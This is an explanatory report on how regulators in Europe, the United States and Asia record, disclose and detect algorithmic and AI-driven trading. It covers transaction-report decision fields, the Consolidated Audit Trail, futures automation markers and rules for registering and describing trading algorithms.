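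Order records will not get the same code. If a member has no reporting duty of its own and a person made the decision, the venue will leave the field blank.

#### Clients with direct access

Another new code, DEAU, will appear in the execution field when a firm has given a client direct electronic access and nobody at the firm decided how to execute the trade. Firms currently use NORE for these trades, so the FCA cannot distinguish them from others in which the client made the execution decision. Most respondents preferred a new code to a new field. Direct access suits clients that trade by computer, so the change should make some automated trading easier to find. But people can use direct access too, and the code gives no information about the client's software.

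#### Trades that drop out

The FCA will stop requiring transaction reports for about 7 million instruments that trade only on EU venues, and for all derivatives based on currencies, so British reports will no longer include the decision fields for those trades. In 2024, instruments listed in its database only because of EU venues accounted for 8% of reports. EU authorities receive reports of trades on their own venues, and the FCA plans to ask firms for anything else it needs.

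For currency derivatives, the FCA will rely mainly on reports made under a separate set of rules, UK EMIR. These reports have more detail on exchange rates. They do not include personal identifying information, which is one reason the FCA is not using them to replace transaction reports for other derivatives. Since August 2026, firms that report currency derivatives under UK EMIR have been able to stop sending transaction reports for them, according to Regulation Tomorrow.

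The FCA's new table also appears to contain a drafting mistake. A note makes fields 41 to 52 "not applicable" when the instrument is on the FCA's published list, because the FCA can take the details from the list. The list can supply fields 41 to 50, which describe the instrument, but not fields 51 and 52, which identify the investment and execution decision-makers. Read literally, the note would remove the decision fields from reports on nearly every listed share. The FCA almost certainly did not intend this, since it also created new codes for these fields. It had planned to consult in October 2026 on the detailed checks that its systems will apply to reports, and could correct the note then.

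### Europe's plan to report once

The EU is considering a more ambitious redesign. In July 2026 ESMA set out a "report once" plan that would spare firms from reporting the same transaction separately under different rules. The new system would start in 2031 at the earliest.

The FCA and the Bank of England had also considered a single report for the three main regimes, which cover securities trading, derivatives and securities lending, but decided against it. Fewer than 8% of British firms have to report under more than one of these regimes. Those firms are among the largest and send 85% of the data, so they would gain the most from a single report. But the other firms would have to adapt to a more complicated template than the one they use now, and the authorities concluded that rebuilding everyone's systems would cost too much. They prefer to harmonise the existing reports gradually, and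 have set up a taskforce with the industry to work on it.

Unless the EU amends RTS 22 sooner, the two systems will therefore differ for at least three years after the British rules take effect. A portfolio manager in Paris that relies on a broker to report its trades will still have to give the broker the designation of the algorithm that chose them, while one in London will have to disclose it only if the FCA asks.

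## What do US trading records show about who or what placed an order?

For shares and listed options, US regulators use the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders and trades. It is better than European transaction reports at following an order from broker to broker, but it lacks their field for the person or algorithm behind an investment decision. In 2026 the SEC removed customers' names from the CAT, so regulators now have to ask a broker whose order it is. Futures have separate records, which mark orders as automated or manual.

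### Following an order between brokers

The SEC adopted the rule requiring the CAT in 2012 and approved the plan for it in 2016. The stock and options exchanges own the database jointly with FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the owners reported in July 2024 that the CAT was fully in place.

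Suppose a hedge fund asks Broker A to buy 50,000 shares. Broker A sends 30,000 to an exchange and passes the other 20,000 to Broker B, which tries two more exchanges and cancels part of the order. Each firm reports when it receives, routes, changes, cancels or trades an order, using its own order numbers. The CAT's operator, FINRA CAT, links these reports by matching the number on each outgoing order to the number on the corresponding incoming one, a method the plan calls a "daisy chain". It then gives all the linked events a single code. A regulator who starts with a suspicious trade on one exchange can trace it back to the fund's original instruction and find everything else that resulted from that instruction.

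Linking the order records takes several days. In March 2026 the SEC approved cost-cutting changes in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* (2026). The changes moved the deadline for the final linked version from the fifth day after the trade to the sixth, and let exchanges stop reporting orders they reject. The exchanges said they had never used the rejected messages for regulatory purposes. An earlier change had already exempted options market makers' quotes from linking.

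The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) tracks an order from the point when a broker receives or originates it. If a hedge fund's model compared 500 companies before choosing one, the CAT contains no record of that comparison.

### The algorithm codes

Brokers add the code "ALG" to an order that arrives with an instruction to execute it using a trading algorithm, according to the CAT NMS Plan's guidance for brokers, *How should Industry Members populate handling instructions for orders received or originated*. An instruction to trade at the day's volume-weighted average price counts as such an instruction, because a broker would normally use an algorithm to spread the order over the day.

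The ALG code records an instruction to use an algorithm, so an order can pass through an algorithm without carrying the code. If a fund leaves the method to Broker A, and a trader there decides to use the firm's own algorithm, Broker A must not put ALG on the fund's order or on the smaller orders the algorithm sends out. If the trader instead chooses an algorithm at Broker B, the code goes on the order sent from Broker A to Broker B, but still not on the fund's original order. The guidance said that a field would be added later for cases in which a broker chose an algorithm without being told to.

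A second code, "ALGS", covers strategies whose instructions leave out some of an order's terms. In an example from the CAT NMS Plan's *What reportable events are CAT Reporters required to report to the CAT*, a customer gives a broker's algorithm a list of ten options that it may trade. The broker reports an order for each of the ten, with a quantity of zero if the customer set no maximum. This is a little closer to delegated choice, since the algorithm may trade only three of them. But the broker would use the same code whether the algorithm was a simple formula or a neural network.

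Both codes describe how to carry out an order, so they don't show whether a person or an AI chose the trade. An order is marked ALG when a fund manager picks a share through their own research and asks for the average price, but not when a language model picks a share and sends an ordinary limit order.

### Account codes and customer codes

The CAT also contains two codes for the account and customer behind an order. The broker assigns each account a Firm Designated ID. The CAT then assigns each customer a CAT Customer ID, which is meant to be the same at every broker.

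The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* (2026), issued on 13 January, describes how the customer code works without storing anyone's social security number. The broker runs the customer's tax number through a mathematical function and sends only the result, separately from its other data. An isolated part of the CAT transforms that result again to produce the customer code, which the broker never sees. If a fund has accounts at two brokers, both start from the same tax number and get the same result, so both accounts get the same customer code. A regulator can then find all the fund's trading in US shares and listed options, even if the fund split its orders among several brokers.

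This would be very useful for studying how a suspected AI system trades, because the regulator could examine its whole record rather than just one broker's part of it. It works less well for foreign customers, because someone with two passports might give each broker a different one and end up with two codes. The SEC acknowledged this risk, though the CAT's instructions on which document to use reduce it.

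Under the CAT NMS Plan, a customer is either the account holder or anyone else from whom the broker may accept trading instructions for the account. The plan's *Reference Database Technical Specifications for Industry Members* (2026) has a "hasDiscretion" field and separate role codes for account holders who can trade, account holders who can't, authorised traders who work for the broker, and authorised traders who don't. In principle, a regulator could therefore see that a fund owns an account but someone else has authority to trade it.

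An AI agent would not have its own customer code, because the codes are built from tax numbers and government identity documents, which software doesn't have. If an agent placed orders with a manager's login, the orders would presumably appear under the code of the manager or the manager's firm.

### The names come out

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) originally held names, addresses and dates of birth as well as codes. In 2020 the SEC dropped social security numbers and full birth dates. In February 2025 it let brokers stop reporting the names, addresses and birth years of most American individuals. By September 2025, about 12% of customer records contained dummy values instead of the real details.

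The January 2026 order made the change permanent and extended it to everyone, including foreign individuals and companies. It ended the reporting of employer identification numbers, the tax numbers that US companies use. It also required the CAT to delete the personal data it already held or make it inaccessible to regulators. This data includes the names of authorised traders, which had been the CAT's most direct record of which people could give orders for an account, though they never showed that a named person had chosen a particular trade.

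The January order kept two other identifiers, the LEI and the number that the SEC gives to large traders, because the SEC reasoned that both could help regulators identify companies once the names had gone. Ten weeks later, the March amendment also removed both, as FINRA CAT's *Reference Database Reporting* (2026) explains. Since 27 July 2026, brokers have been allowed to omit all these fields, and the CAT discards any they still send. It is due to reject any file that contains them from 7 December, and the CAT NMS Plan's *Reference Database* (2026) timetable gave the same date in July. The role codes for authorised traders are not among the fields to be removed.

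Only 37,627 of the about 4.2 million US legal entities in the CAT, or less than 1%, had an LEI on file in the first place. Large investment funds are probably over-represented among them, so losing the LEIs could matter more for supervising funds than the percentage suggests.

### From a code to a person

To identify the customer behind a code, a regulator now looks up the accounts attached to it, picks a broker that reported one of them, and asks that broker for the name. Regulators usually make this request through "electronic blue sheets", a system from the 1980s. Brokers must supply the customer's name, address, tax number and employer, among other details. Blue sheets cover only completed trades, so the regulator still needs the CAT to see the orders.

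Going from a name to a customer code is harder. A regulator can still search for the code using a person's social security number or a company's tax number. But suppose it has only a tip that someone named Jane Miller is letting an AI agent manipulate small-company shares. It can no longer search the CAT for her name, and if it doesn't know her broker, it might have to send requests to a large number of firms, which the SEC admits could be impractical.

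Even if a request succeeds, the regulator learns only who holds the account and who the broker has on file as authorised to trade. It would have to question the fund manager to find out whether a person or a model chose the shares.

### Was it worth it?

The main argument for the cuts is security. A single database of the names and addresses of nearly everyone who trades American shares would attract criminals, who could use it to impersonate customers and get into their accounts. SIFMA, the trade body for securities firms, had opposed collecting personal data in the CAT from the start. FINRA, which uses the CAT for its own surveillance, said it did not need everyone's names to oversee the market effectively. The exchanges estimated that the cuts would save $7–9 million a year, after a one-off cost of $4.5–5.5 million.

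Some in the industry think the remaining codes still reveal too much. SIFMA's members pointed out that once a regulator has matched a person to a customer code, it can follow that person's trading indefinitely, even without evidence of wrongdoing. The Financial Information Forum, another industry group, argued that there are only a billion possible social security numbers, so someone who obtained the intermediate results could run every number through the function and find the matches. The exchanges replied that they keep those results in an isolated database that very few staff can access, and that the customer codes would not work without them.

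Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, opposed the January amendment. It argued that identifying the people behind orders was one of the CAT's basic purposes, and that the SEC would be slower to catch manipulators without it. It also doubted that the change would protect investors much, because hackers could steal the same details from banks and brokers.

The SEC conceded part of this. Its staff had found that getting a name from a broker could take materially longer than looking it up, though the delay did not generally impede investigations. The SEC also said the effort of making these requests might force regulators to drop or change some of their work, and that losing foreign customers' details could delay "swift and covert actions" to protect US markets.

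The security argument seems fairly strong for individual investors, because regulators can still get a name when they have a reason to. It is much weaker for LEIs, which are public codes for organisations and would be of very little use to a thief. The case for removing LEIs has to rest on cost and on regulators not needing them. A group of exchanges run by the New York Stock Exchange's owner did say it could manage without them.

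### The CAT under review

In April 2026 the SEC requested public comment on the CAT's purpose, scope, design, funding and security, and on older systems such as the blue sheets. It did so through a concept release, a document it uses to gather views before making any formal proposal.

Cost is a large part of the reason. In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The 2025 budget was initially over $248 million and was later cut to about $188 million, and the 2026 budget is about $156 million. The plan assumed roughly 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024. The exchanges expected the March package to save another $55–73 million a year.

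The customer code could also be abolished, since the exchanges asked for views on ending both the code and the database behind it when they proposed the March package. The New York Stock Exchange group had already said that it needed the codes for its regulatory work and that the database should be abolished only once there was a replacement. The Financial Information Forum would rather retire the blue sheets and have regulators send account codes to brokers through a new automated system, an idea the SEC has encouraged. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, filed its own petition for new rules in January 2026.

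The CAT is also being challenged in court. In 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's order on how to pay for it, and the industry challenged the replacement in March 2026. A separate case in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require the database at all.

Abolishing the customer code would hinder efforts to spot AI trading far more than removing the names would. A regulator can ask for a missing name, but without a common code it would have to work out which accounts at which brokers belonged to the same fund before it could study how the fund trades.

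### Large traders

The SEC keeps a separate register of large traders, based on control over trading rather than ownership. A person or firm must file Form 13H if it exercises investment discretion over accounts that together trade at least 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a calendar month. A fund's trades can therefore require the manager who chooses its investments to file, but not the savers who own the fund.

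The SEC gives each large trader a number, which the trader must give to its brokers. Now that the CAT no longer includes these numbers, the SEC gets large traders' transactions from brokers through the blue sheet system. Brokers must also watch for customers who appear to be large traders but haven't registered.

Of the US share-trading records, Form 13H probably comes closest to naming an investment decision-maker. But a manager whose language model picks every share still counts as the one exercising discretion, and files the form the same way as a manager who picks shares personally. The thresholds also leave out smaller funds. A fund that manages $50 million and replaces a tenth of its portfolio each week would trade about $10 million of shares a week, counting both purchases and sales, which is well below both thresholds. The Financial Information Forum thinks the large-trader rules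 should be reconsidered, since regulators can use the CAT to add up a customer's trading. The SEC also asked about the rules in its April release.

### Futures: who runs the machine

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees US futures markets, which the CAT does not cover. The futures exchanges' own order records contain more information about automation than the CAT does.

At CME Group, the largest US futures exchange operator, every electronic order carries an operator ID and a marker showing whether it was entered manually or automatically. The ID identifies the person who entered a manual order, or the person or team that runs or monitors an automated system. The exchange can therefore directly contact someone who should know what the program was doing. A European algorithm designation instead identifies the program, so the supervisor has to find out who runs or monitors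 it.

The marker depends on how the order reached the exchange. An order is manual if a person types or clicks it in and the whole order goes to the market at once. It is automated if a computer generates it or manages its submission. If a language model recommends buying ten oil contracts and a trader types in the order, the order is manual. If a trader decides to buy 1,000 contracts after reading the news and uses a program to split the purchase into smaller orders, those orders are automated. Anyone who used the marker to tell whether an AI made the investment decision would be wrong in both cases.

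It is still a good measure of automation more broadly, and CFTC staff have used it that way. In 2015, CFTC economists Richard Haynes and John Roberts studied trading at CME from late 2012 to late 2014. Automated orders accounted for about 80% of the volume in currency futures, just under half in energy and metals, and about 40% in agricultural products. A 2019 CFTC staff study found that the automated share had kept rising in major futures markets, without a matching rise in volatility. These figures are now old, and most of the programs behind them were probably conventional, but they are based on actual trading, unlike the surveys of AI use.

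The CFTC also collects the names of those who own and control trading accounts, using Form 102. Brokers file the form for accounts with large positions, and for accounts that trade heavily even if they hold nothing overnight. When the CFTC adopted the current version in 2013, it set the threshold for heavy trading at 50 contracts of one product in a day. The CFTC can then send the trader Form 40 to collect details of its business, its owners and who controls its trading.

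CFTC rules define the controller of a heavily traded account as a natural person who actually directs its trading. This comes closer than anything in the CAT to identifying who makes the decisions, but it allows only a human to be named. If a model picks every trade and a manager approves them without review, the broker will still enter the manager or someone else at the firm. The CFTC would then know whom to contact, and might learn about the model by asking. Regulation AT, which the CFTC proposed in 2015 and later withdrew, would have put duties on algorithmic traders themselves.

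### Three records side by side

| | US futures order (CME) | US share order (CAT) | EU share trade (transaction report) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of automation | Manual or automated marker on every electronic order | ALG, if the order came with an instruction to use an algorithm | Code for the algorithm responsible for the decision or the execution |
| Person or algorithm behind the investment decision | Not recorded | Not recorded | Recorded if the decision was made within the reporting firm |
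| Route to a human being | Operator ID; Form 102 for larger accounts | Customer and account codes, then a request to the broker | Personal code, or a request to the firm |
| Cancelled orders | Included | Included | Kept separately by trading venues |

Suppose a hedge fund lets a language model choose all its investments. The model sends orders for share index futures directly to CME, and buys American and French shares through brokers, asking for the average price each time. The futures orders carry the automated marker and the ID of whoever monitors the system. The order for American shares carries the code ALG. For the French shares, the broker enters its own execution algorithm and leaves the investment decision field blank. If the fund replaced the model with a committee of five people and kept the same trading software and brokers, all three records could stay the same.

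## What must firms tell supervisors about their algorithms?

Supervisors often can't tell from trading records whether an AI or a committee made a decision, but they can require firms to describe their algorithms. In the EU and the UK, a firm notifies its supervisor that it trades algorithmically, keeps detailed records, and hands them over on request. China, India and Japan require some traders to register or file reports before they start. None of these regimes classifies algorithms by whether they use AI, so a supervisor will usually learn that an algorithm uses AI only if the firm mentions it or an official asks.

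### Notification and testing in Europe

Article 17 of MiFID II requires an investment firm that trades algorithmically to notify its home supervisor and the supervisor of any trading venue where it does so as a member. Supervisors learn little from this notification, because the definition of algorithmic trading covers everyday execution software and most professional trading firms fall within it.

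The home supervisor can then demand a description of the firm's strategies and details of its trading limits, main risk controls and tests. If a supervisor noticed the designation EQ0533 in hundreds of trade reports, it could use this power to ask Marie Roy's firm what EQ0533 does. An honest firm would presumably disclose that EQ0533 is a language model.

The power doesn't cover every fund. ESMA notes that Article 17 extends to some firms that don't need authorisation under MiFID II, but only if they are members or participants of a trading venue. A hedge fund manager that sends its orders through a broker usually falls outside Article 17, and its models don't appear in trade reports either.

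Direct electronic access is a partial exception. A broker that provides it must vet the client first and make sure the client follows the algorithmic trading rules. If the client isn't an investment firm, ESMA holds the broker solely responsible for the client's compliance. A supervisor might therefore learn about a hedge fund's model from its broker, if the broker asked good questions.

The detailed requirements are in a technical standard called RTS 6. Before using an algorithm, a firm must check that it works with the venue's systems, behaves as intended and won't contribute to disorderly trading. The firm must also show that its systems could handle twice the highest message volume of the past six months. For each material change to its trading software, the firm must record what changed and when, who made the change and who approved it.

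Every year the firm's risk management staff must also assess its algorithms, governance and compliance, and write a validation report for senior managers to approve. RTS 6 doesn't require the firm to send this report to its supervisor, but the supervisor can ask for it.

What firms report depends on what they count as an algorithm or a strategy. ESMA worries that firms may overlook algorithms inside software they have bought. It also says that some firms could treat trading across many instruments and venues as one strategy, while others could report thousands. It now defines a strategy as decision logic that autonomously pursues a defined trading objective and results in observable trading behaviour.

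This definition is awkward for a general-purpose model. If Roy's firm tells a language model to find undervalued European companies, the model might buy banks in March, then sell them all in May and buy airlines. The objective hasn't changed, so the firm could reasonably call this a single strategy. The firm's description of the strategy would still be accurate in May, but the supervisor would learn almost nothing from it about what the model was now buying.

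### What ESMA expects of firms that use AI

ESMA's February 2026 briefing recommends that firms and supervisors take account of AI under two existing requirements, but it doesn't create new duties for AI.

ESMA tells national supervisors to check how firms have considered AI in their annual self-assessments. Firms that use AI within or alongside their trading systems should address it specifically in the self-assessment, according to the law firm Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*. If firms follow this advice, the self-assessment will probably be the easiest place for an EU supervisor to find a written statement that a firm trades with AI.

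Compliance staff must also have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. ESMA concludes from this that the algorithms should be explainable, and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. CMS points out that many AI tools may not be explainable.

How serious this problem is depends on what counts as an explanation. Almost any firm could say that its model scores 500 companies using their accounts and recent news, and that the firm buys the 50 with the highest scores. Explaining why one company ranked 49th on Tuesday and 51st on Wednesday would be much harder. A "general understanding" seems to require only the first kind of explanation, and that is enough to show that a model picks the shares.

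ESMA has also seen firms use deep learning, reinforcement learning and generative AI to produce trading signals. Conventional algorithms then turn the signals into orders, often with no human involved. ESMA wants firms to consider the risks of these signals when they set their pre-trade controls. These controls block orders that are too large or too far from the market price, whether the order came from a model or a person.

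The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI systems, adds little for now to what firms must tell supervisors about trading algorithms. Its strictest requirements for permitted systems apply to uses it classes as high-risk. According to CMS, these include credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not trading. Trading systems that deal directly with the public may have to meet transparency requirements, which mainly help their users.

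ESMA notes that the list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year. CMS thinks adding trading to the list could make European markets less competitive and would go against regulators' recent preference for handling AI through existing financial rules.

### What the FCA found in firms' records

Britain kept its own version of RTS 6. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. The FCA read their latest self-assessments and supporting documents, requested more data and met firms.

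Most firms had a complete inventory of their algorithms. The best inventories described each algorithm's intended behaviour, its owner, the people approved to operate it and the markets it traded in. A supervisor with such an inventory could look up an algorithm's code, such as EQ0533, and quickly find out what the algorithm was for and whom to question.

Other records were weaker. Some inventories didn't name the people approved to run the algorithms, and some self-assessments skipped parts of RTS 6, including IT outsourcing. Compliance staff at some firms lacked the technical knowledge to challenge how the algorithms traded.

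According to the published findings, some firms that bought algorithms from a supplier had a poor understanding of how the supplier had developed them and relied on the supplier's own simulation tests. The findings don't discuss AI, but a firm that rents a language model would probably know even less about how its supplier built it.

The FCA asked two of the firms for attestations, or formal assurances, that they would make progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). As of September 2025, the FCA had made no further data requests since completing the review. The sample was small and didn't include ordinary fund managers, so it provides little evidence about the records of an AI-run fund.

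### Reports before trading in China

China collects more information in advance. Since October 2024, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) has had national rules specifically for "program trading", in which software generates or places orders automatically. Brokers' clients may start program trading only after the broker has checked and confirmed their report, according to a translation of the rules by Conventus Law.

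More detailed exchange rules followed in July 2025. Article 9 of the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *上海证券交易所程序化交易管理实施细则*, its implementing rules on program trading, requires investors to report the type and main content of their strategy, how they execute orders and their maximum order rate. They must also give the name, version and developer of their software. If the main strategy or the software details change, a broker's client must update its report by the fifth trading day of the following month.

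The Shanghai Stock Exchange's reporting form separates investment decisions from execution. Under its instructions, *《上海证券交易所程序化交易投资者信息报告表》填报说明*, investors must state whether they do "quantitative trading", which the form for foreign investors defines as trading in which a program automatically chooses particular securities and when to trade them. Investors who answer no describe only how their software executes orders. This addresses who or what picks the investments more directly than anything in the European notification.

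Investors who answer yes choose from nine types of strategy, including index enhancement, market neutral and "other", but none specifically for AI. A fund that uses a language model to read company accounts and pick shares would probably choose "quantitative long", as would a fund that ranks the same companies by a simple formula. Investors must also summarise their strategy and could mention the model there.

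The software developer's name could help show whether different firms use the same system, which European algorithm designations can't do. If forty funds named the same developer, the exchange could examine whether they tended to sell together. But a fund that writes its own program around a commercial language model might name only itself as the developer.

The exchange regularly compares investors' trading with the strategy and order rate they reported, and can warn or suspend those whose reports don't match. It says that accepting a report is not a judgement on whether a strategy or system is safe or lawful.

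An account counts as high-frequency if it places or cancels at least 300 orders in a second, or 20,000 in a day. Its owner must normally also report where the servers are and provide a test report and a plan for system failures. The order thresholds help identify traders who might overload the exchange, but a language model that runs for a minute before each trade would never reach them.

Since January 2026, foreign investors who buy mainland shares through Hong Kong's Stock Connect link have faced largely the same reporting requirements as mainland investors, and the Shanghai Stock Exchange monitors their trading by the same standards. However, they report to their Hong Kong brokers, which pass the reports on through the Hong Kong exchange, as the Shanghai exchange's *SSE Issues Self-regulatory Rules to Promote Comprehensive Program Trading Oversight* (2025) explains.

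Some foreign investors use swaps, in which a bank pays them the return on shares they don't own. As of May 2026, these investors didn't have to disclose their swaps fully, according to Yang (2026), in *China's New Regulations on Programme Trading*. Yang expected that new derivatives rules due in November might lead to changes. Reporting requirements are also lighter for futures, where only high-frequency traders have to describe their strategies, according to Conventus Law.

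The CSRC's chairman, Wu Qing, promised in June to refine the program trading rules further, according to Xinhua's *China's securities regulator pledges to refine program trading, boost top-tier institutions* (2026).

### Tags in India and registration in Japan

India has the closest equivalent to a registered identifier for each trading algorithm. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) set out its framework for ordinary investors in *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025). After several delays, the framework has applied to all stockbrokers since 1 April 2026, under a timetable from SEBI (2025).

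In India, a broker needs the stock exchange's permission for each algorithm it offers and must seek approval again before changing one. Each algorithm's orders carry an identifier that the exchange issues. The exchange can match that identifier to the broker's application, whereas a European supervisor has to ask the firm what an algorithm's designation means.

According to a summary by ABCAUS, an Indian professional news site, the framework divides algorithms into white-box algorithms, whose logic the user can see and could replicate, and black-box algorithms, whose logic the user doesn't know and can't replicate. The provider of a black-box algorithm must register as a research analyst and maintain a detailed research report on it.

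A language model would almost certainly be a black box, but so would a simple secret rule, such as buying whenever a share's 20-day average price rises above its 50-day average. The classes are therefore not a way to count AI systems, but they are useful for protecting customers, who ought to know when they can't check what they are buying. The provider only has to confirm to the exchange that it has the research report, according to NSE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025), guidance from the National Stock Exchange of India.

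Investors can also connect their own programs to a broker through an API, which lets software send orders directly. NSE treats every order sent this way as algorithmic. But at up to ten orders a second, the orders carry a standard tag rather than one that identifies the program. Orders from an investor's AI agent that trades three times a day would therefore carry the same kind of tag as orders from a simple program that trades when a price reaches a set level.

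Since April 2018, Japan has required high-speed traders to register with the Financial Services Agency, or to notify it if they already hold certain licences. The rules cover traders whose programs decide on orders automatically and send them over especially fast connections, for example from a server next to the exchange's own. Traders must describe their strategies, which fall into four broad types: market making, arbitrage, directional trading and other. Brokers may not accept high-speed orders from unregistered traders, which makes it harder for foreign firms to ignore the rules.

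These regimes would give authorities very different information about an AI system that makes ten trades a week:

| Regime | Would it cover the system? | What would the authorities receive? |
|---|---|---|
| EU and UK | Yes, if an investment firm or a member of a trading venue uses it for algorithmic trading | Notice that the firm trades algorithmically, and details on request |
| China (shares) | Yes, if it sets all the main terms and timing of its orders, or runs on custom software | Strategy type and summary, with the software's name, version and developer |
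| India (retail) | Yes, if its orders reach a broker through an API | A standard tag on each order if the investor wrote the program |
| Japan | Only if it uses a high-speed connection | Strategy type and a description of the business |

### Developers and source code in the United States

Since January 2017, the American regulator FINRA has required certain staff at its member firms to register as securities traders and pass an exam. The requirement covers those primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for trading shares, and those who supervise this work day to day.

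Registration gives FINRA someone to hold responsible who should know how the algorithm works, but not a description of the algorithm. It applies only to brokers, so a developer who builds a stock-picking model at a hedge fund doesn't normally have to register, and neither does an engineer at the AI company that supplied the model.

The CFTC's Regulation AT, proposed in 2015, would have gone much further for futures. It would have required some algorithmic traders to register, test their systems and keep a repository of their source code, the instructions programmers write. CFTC staff and the Department of Justice could have inspected the code without a subpoena, as they can with ordinary business records.

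Trading firms objected that source code was among their most valuable secrets, and that a government agency might leak it or lose it to hackers. J. Christopher Giancarlo, then a CFTC commissioner and later its chairman, argued that firms should keep the legal protection of a subpoena. In 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise that would require staff to get either a subpoena or the commissioners' approval for a special request. This didn't satisfy the opponents, and in 2020 the CFTC withdrew Regulation AT and instead adopted general principles for how futures exchanges should manage the risks of electronic trading. The CFTC can still subpoena source code in an investigation.

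China also dropped a proposal to make investors disclose their source code. The requirement was in a 2015 draft of its program trading rules, but the CSRC left it out of the 2024 rules, according to Simmons & Simmons' *New Regulations on Program Trading in the Chinese Securities Market*. The law firm called this "a pleasing development".

### Models that change and models that belong to someone else

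Disclosure works best for an algorithm that stays the same after the firm describes it. ESMA says it is good practice for firms to consider retesting after they retrain a machine learning component. It also warns that many small recalibrations could add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

A firm that retrains its model every night can automate some of the tests and save a copy of each version. But its written description of the model, perhaps that it predicts next week's returns from prices and news, might not change for years. In China, the firm could go through a month of nightly versions before it had to update its report, and it isn't clear that retraining would count as a new software version. India requires approval for every change, which would be almost unworkable for such a model if exchanges applied the rule to retraining.

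A model from an outside AI company is harder to examine. ESMA expects the investment firm's contracts to provide access to testing documents and an unconditional right to suspend the algorithm. The firm can easily suspend the algorithm by no longer sending its orders, but getting the documents may be much harder, because a small fund has little power to make a large AI company reveal how it trained its model. The supplier might also update the model without the fund noticing.

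CMS observes that unregulated companies increasingly develop trading algorithms and sell them to regulated firms. Article 17 lets supervisors question the investment firm, but the firm may not know the answers when it has bought the algorithm. It can still test the model on its own investment tasks and disclose the results. Supervisors would learn more about the firm's trading from those results than from the supplier's general test scores.

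### Would code, logs or stated reasons explain a trade?

The source code of a fixed rule can explain a trade completely. For example, if the rule is to sell a share when its price falls below 90, a fall to 89.95 is the whole reason for the sale.

If a firm trades using a language model, its own code might be a few hundred lines that collect the news, send it to the model and turn the answer into an order. This code wouldn't show why the model preferred one company to another, and the model's internal numbers would be extremely difficult to interpret even if the supplier handed them over. But the code would show whether the model's answer went straight to the market or waited for a person to approve it. Regulation AT's repositories would have been quite useful for establishing that an AI made the investment decisions, but much less useful for explaining them.

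Logs can show what happened in a particular case. A good log would record the information the model received, the model version, the model's answer, any human approval and the resulting order. If Roy approved 300 proposals in a month, each within two seconds, her firm would struggle to argue that she had considered them carefully.

An investigator could also use the log to rerun the decision. If the model bought a share after reading an earnings report and a rumour on social media, the investigator could remove the rumour and see whether the model still bought the share. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so this might take dozens of runs. The investigator would also need the same version of the model, which the supplier may have withdrawn.

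The model's stated reasons are the easiest evidence to read but the least reliable. Experiments have shown that language models' explanations can omit a factor that changed their answer. In this example, the explanation might cite strong earnings and omit the rumour, even if the model wouldn't have bought without it. Investigators can still treat the explanation as a hypothesis to test.

The legal scholar Lü Tongtao (吕) has proposed that China require explainability reports for trading algorithms, so that regulators can better understand the algorithms' strategies and logic. Such reports could describe a system's design and how the firm tested it. They would be much less convincing if they relied on explanations the model generates for its own trades.

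Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, so neither expressly requires a firm to keep a model's prompts and answers. A supervisor that wanted to rerun the model's decision on a suspicious trade six months later might find that the firm had kept the order and the approval but deleted all the model's inputs.

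## Can AI trading be recognised from how it trades?

Analysts can often tell from trading data that an account belongs to a fast automated trader, and researchers have had some success in telling such traders apart. Recognising an AI is much harder, because the published methods classify accounts by how they trade, and an AI can trade the same way as a person or a program following fixed rules. Some studies detect AI use, but mostly as an average across many traders, without showing which of them used it.

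### From orders to types of trader

An analyst first reduces an account's orders and trades to a few measurements, called features. Common ones are how fast the account reacts to price changes, what share of its orders it cancels, how long it holds what it buys, and how large its net holding gets during the day. In 2010 the SEC described high-frequency traders in similar terms, saying they use very fast programs, hold positions briefly, cancel many orders soon after sending them, and end the day with almost no holdings.

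The analyst can then use the features for classification or clustering. Classification trains a program on accounts whose type is already known, such as 500 that belong to high-frequency traders and 500 that don't, so that it can sort new accounts. Clustering groups accounts with similar features without using known examples, so the analyst has to work out what each group represents.

An account that responds to price changes within a thousandth of a second must be automated, but slow trading doesn't prove that a person is making the decisions. An account that places three orders a week could be run by a person or by a language model that reads a company's financial statements for ten minutes before each order.

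Many features of trading data reflect how an order was executed. If a broker's program splits a purchase into 200 smaller orders, the program sets their size and timing, whether a person or an AI chose the share. To learn about the investment decision, an analyst has to look at which shares the fund bought and sold, and when, which is far less data.

### Sorting traders in the Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) studied the episode using confidential records that CME had given the CFTC, where some of the researchers had worked. The records covered trades by more than 15,000 accounts in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index, on that day and the three days before. They left out orders that never traded, so the researchers couldn't use cancellations.

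Nothing in the data gave an account's type, so Kirilenko and colleagues inferred it from volume and inventory. They were looking for intermediaries, which buy and sell all day without building up a large position. An account had to pass three tests over the three days before the crash:

1. It traded at least 10 contracts on at least one day.
2. Its position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5% of its trading volume that day.
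3. During the day, its position typically stayed within 0.5% of that volume from where it ended.

An account that traded 10,000 contracts a day would have to end the day within about 500 contracts of its starting position, and usually stay within about 50 contracts of its closing position.

The researchers called the 16 most active intermediaries high-frequency traders and the other intermediaries market makers. They classed accounts that ended a day with a position of at least 15% of their volume as fundamental buyers or sellers, those that traded fewer than 10 contracts as small traders, and all remaining accounts as opportunistic traders. On an average day before the crash, 15 high-frequency traders accounted for 34% of trading volume, and 189 market makers for another 10%.

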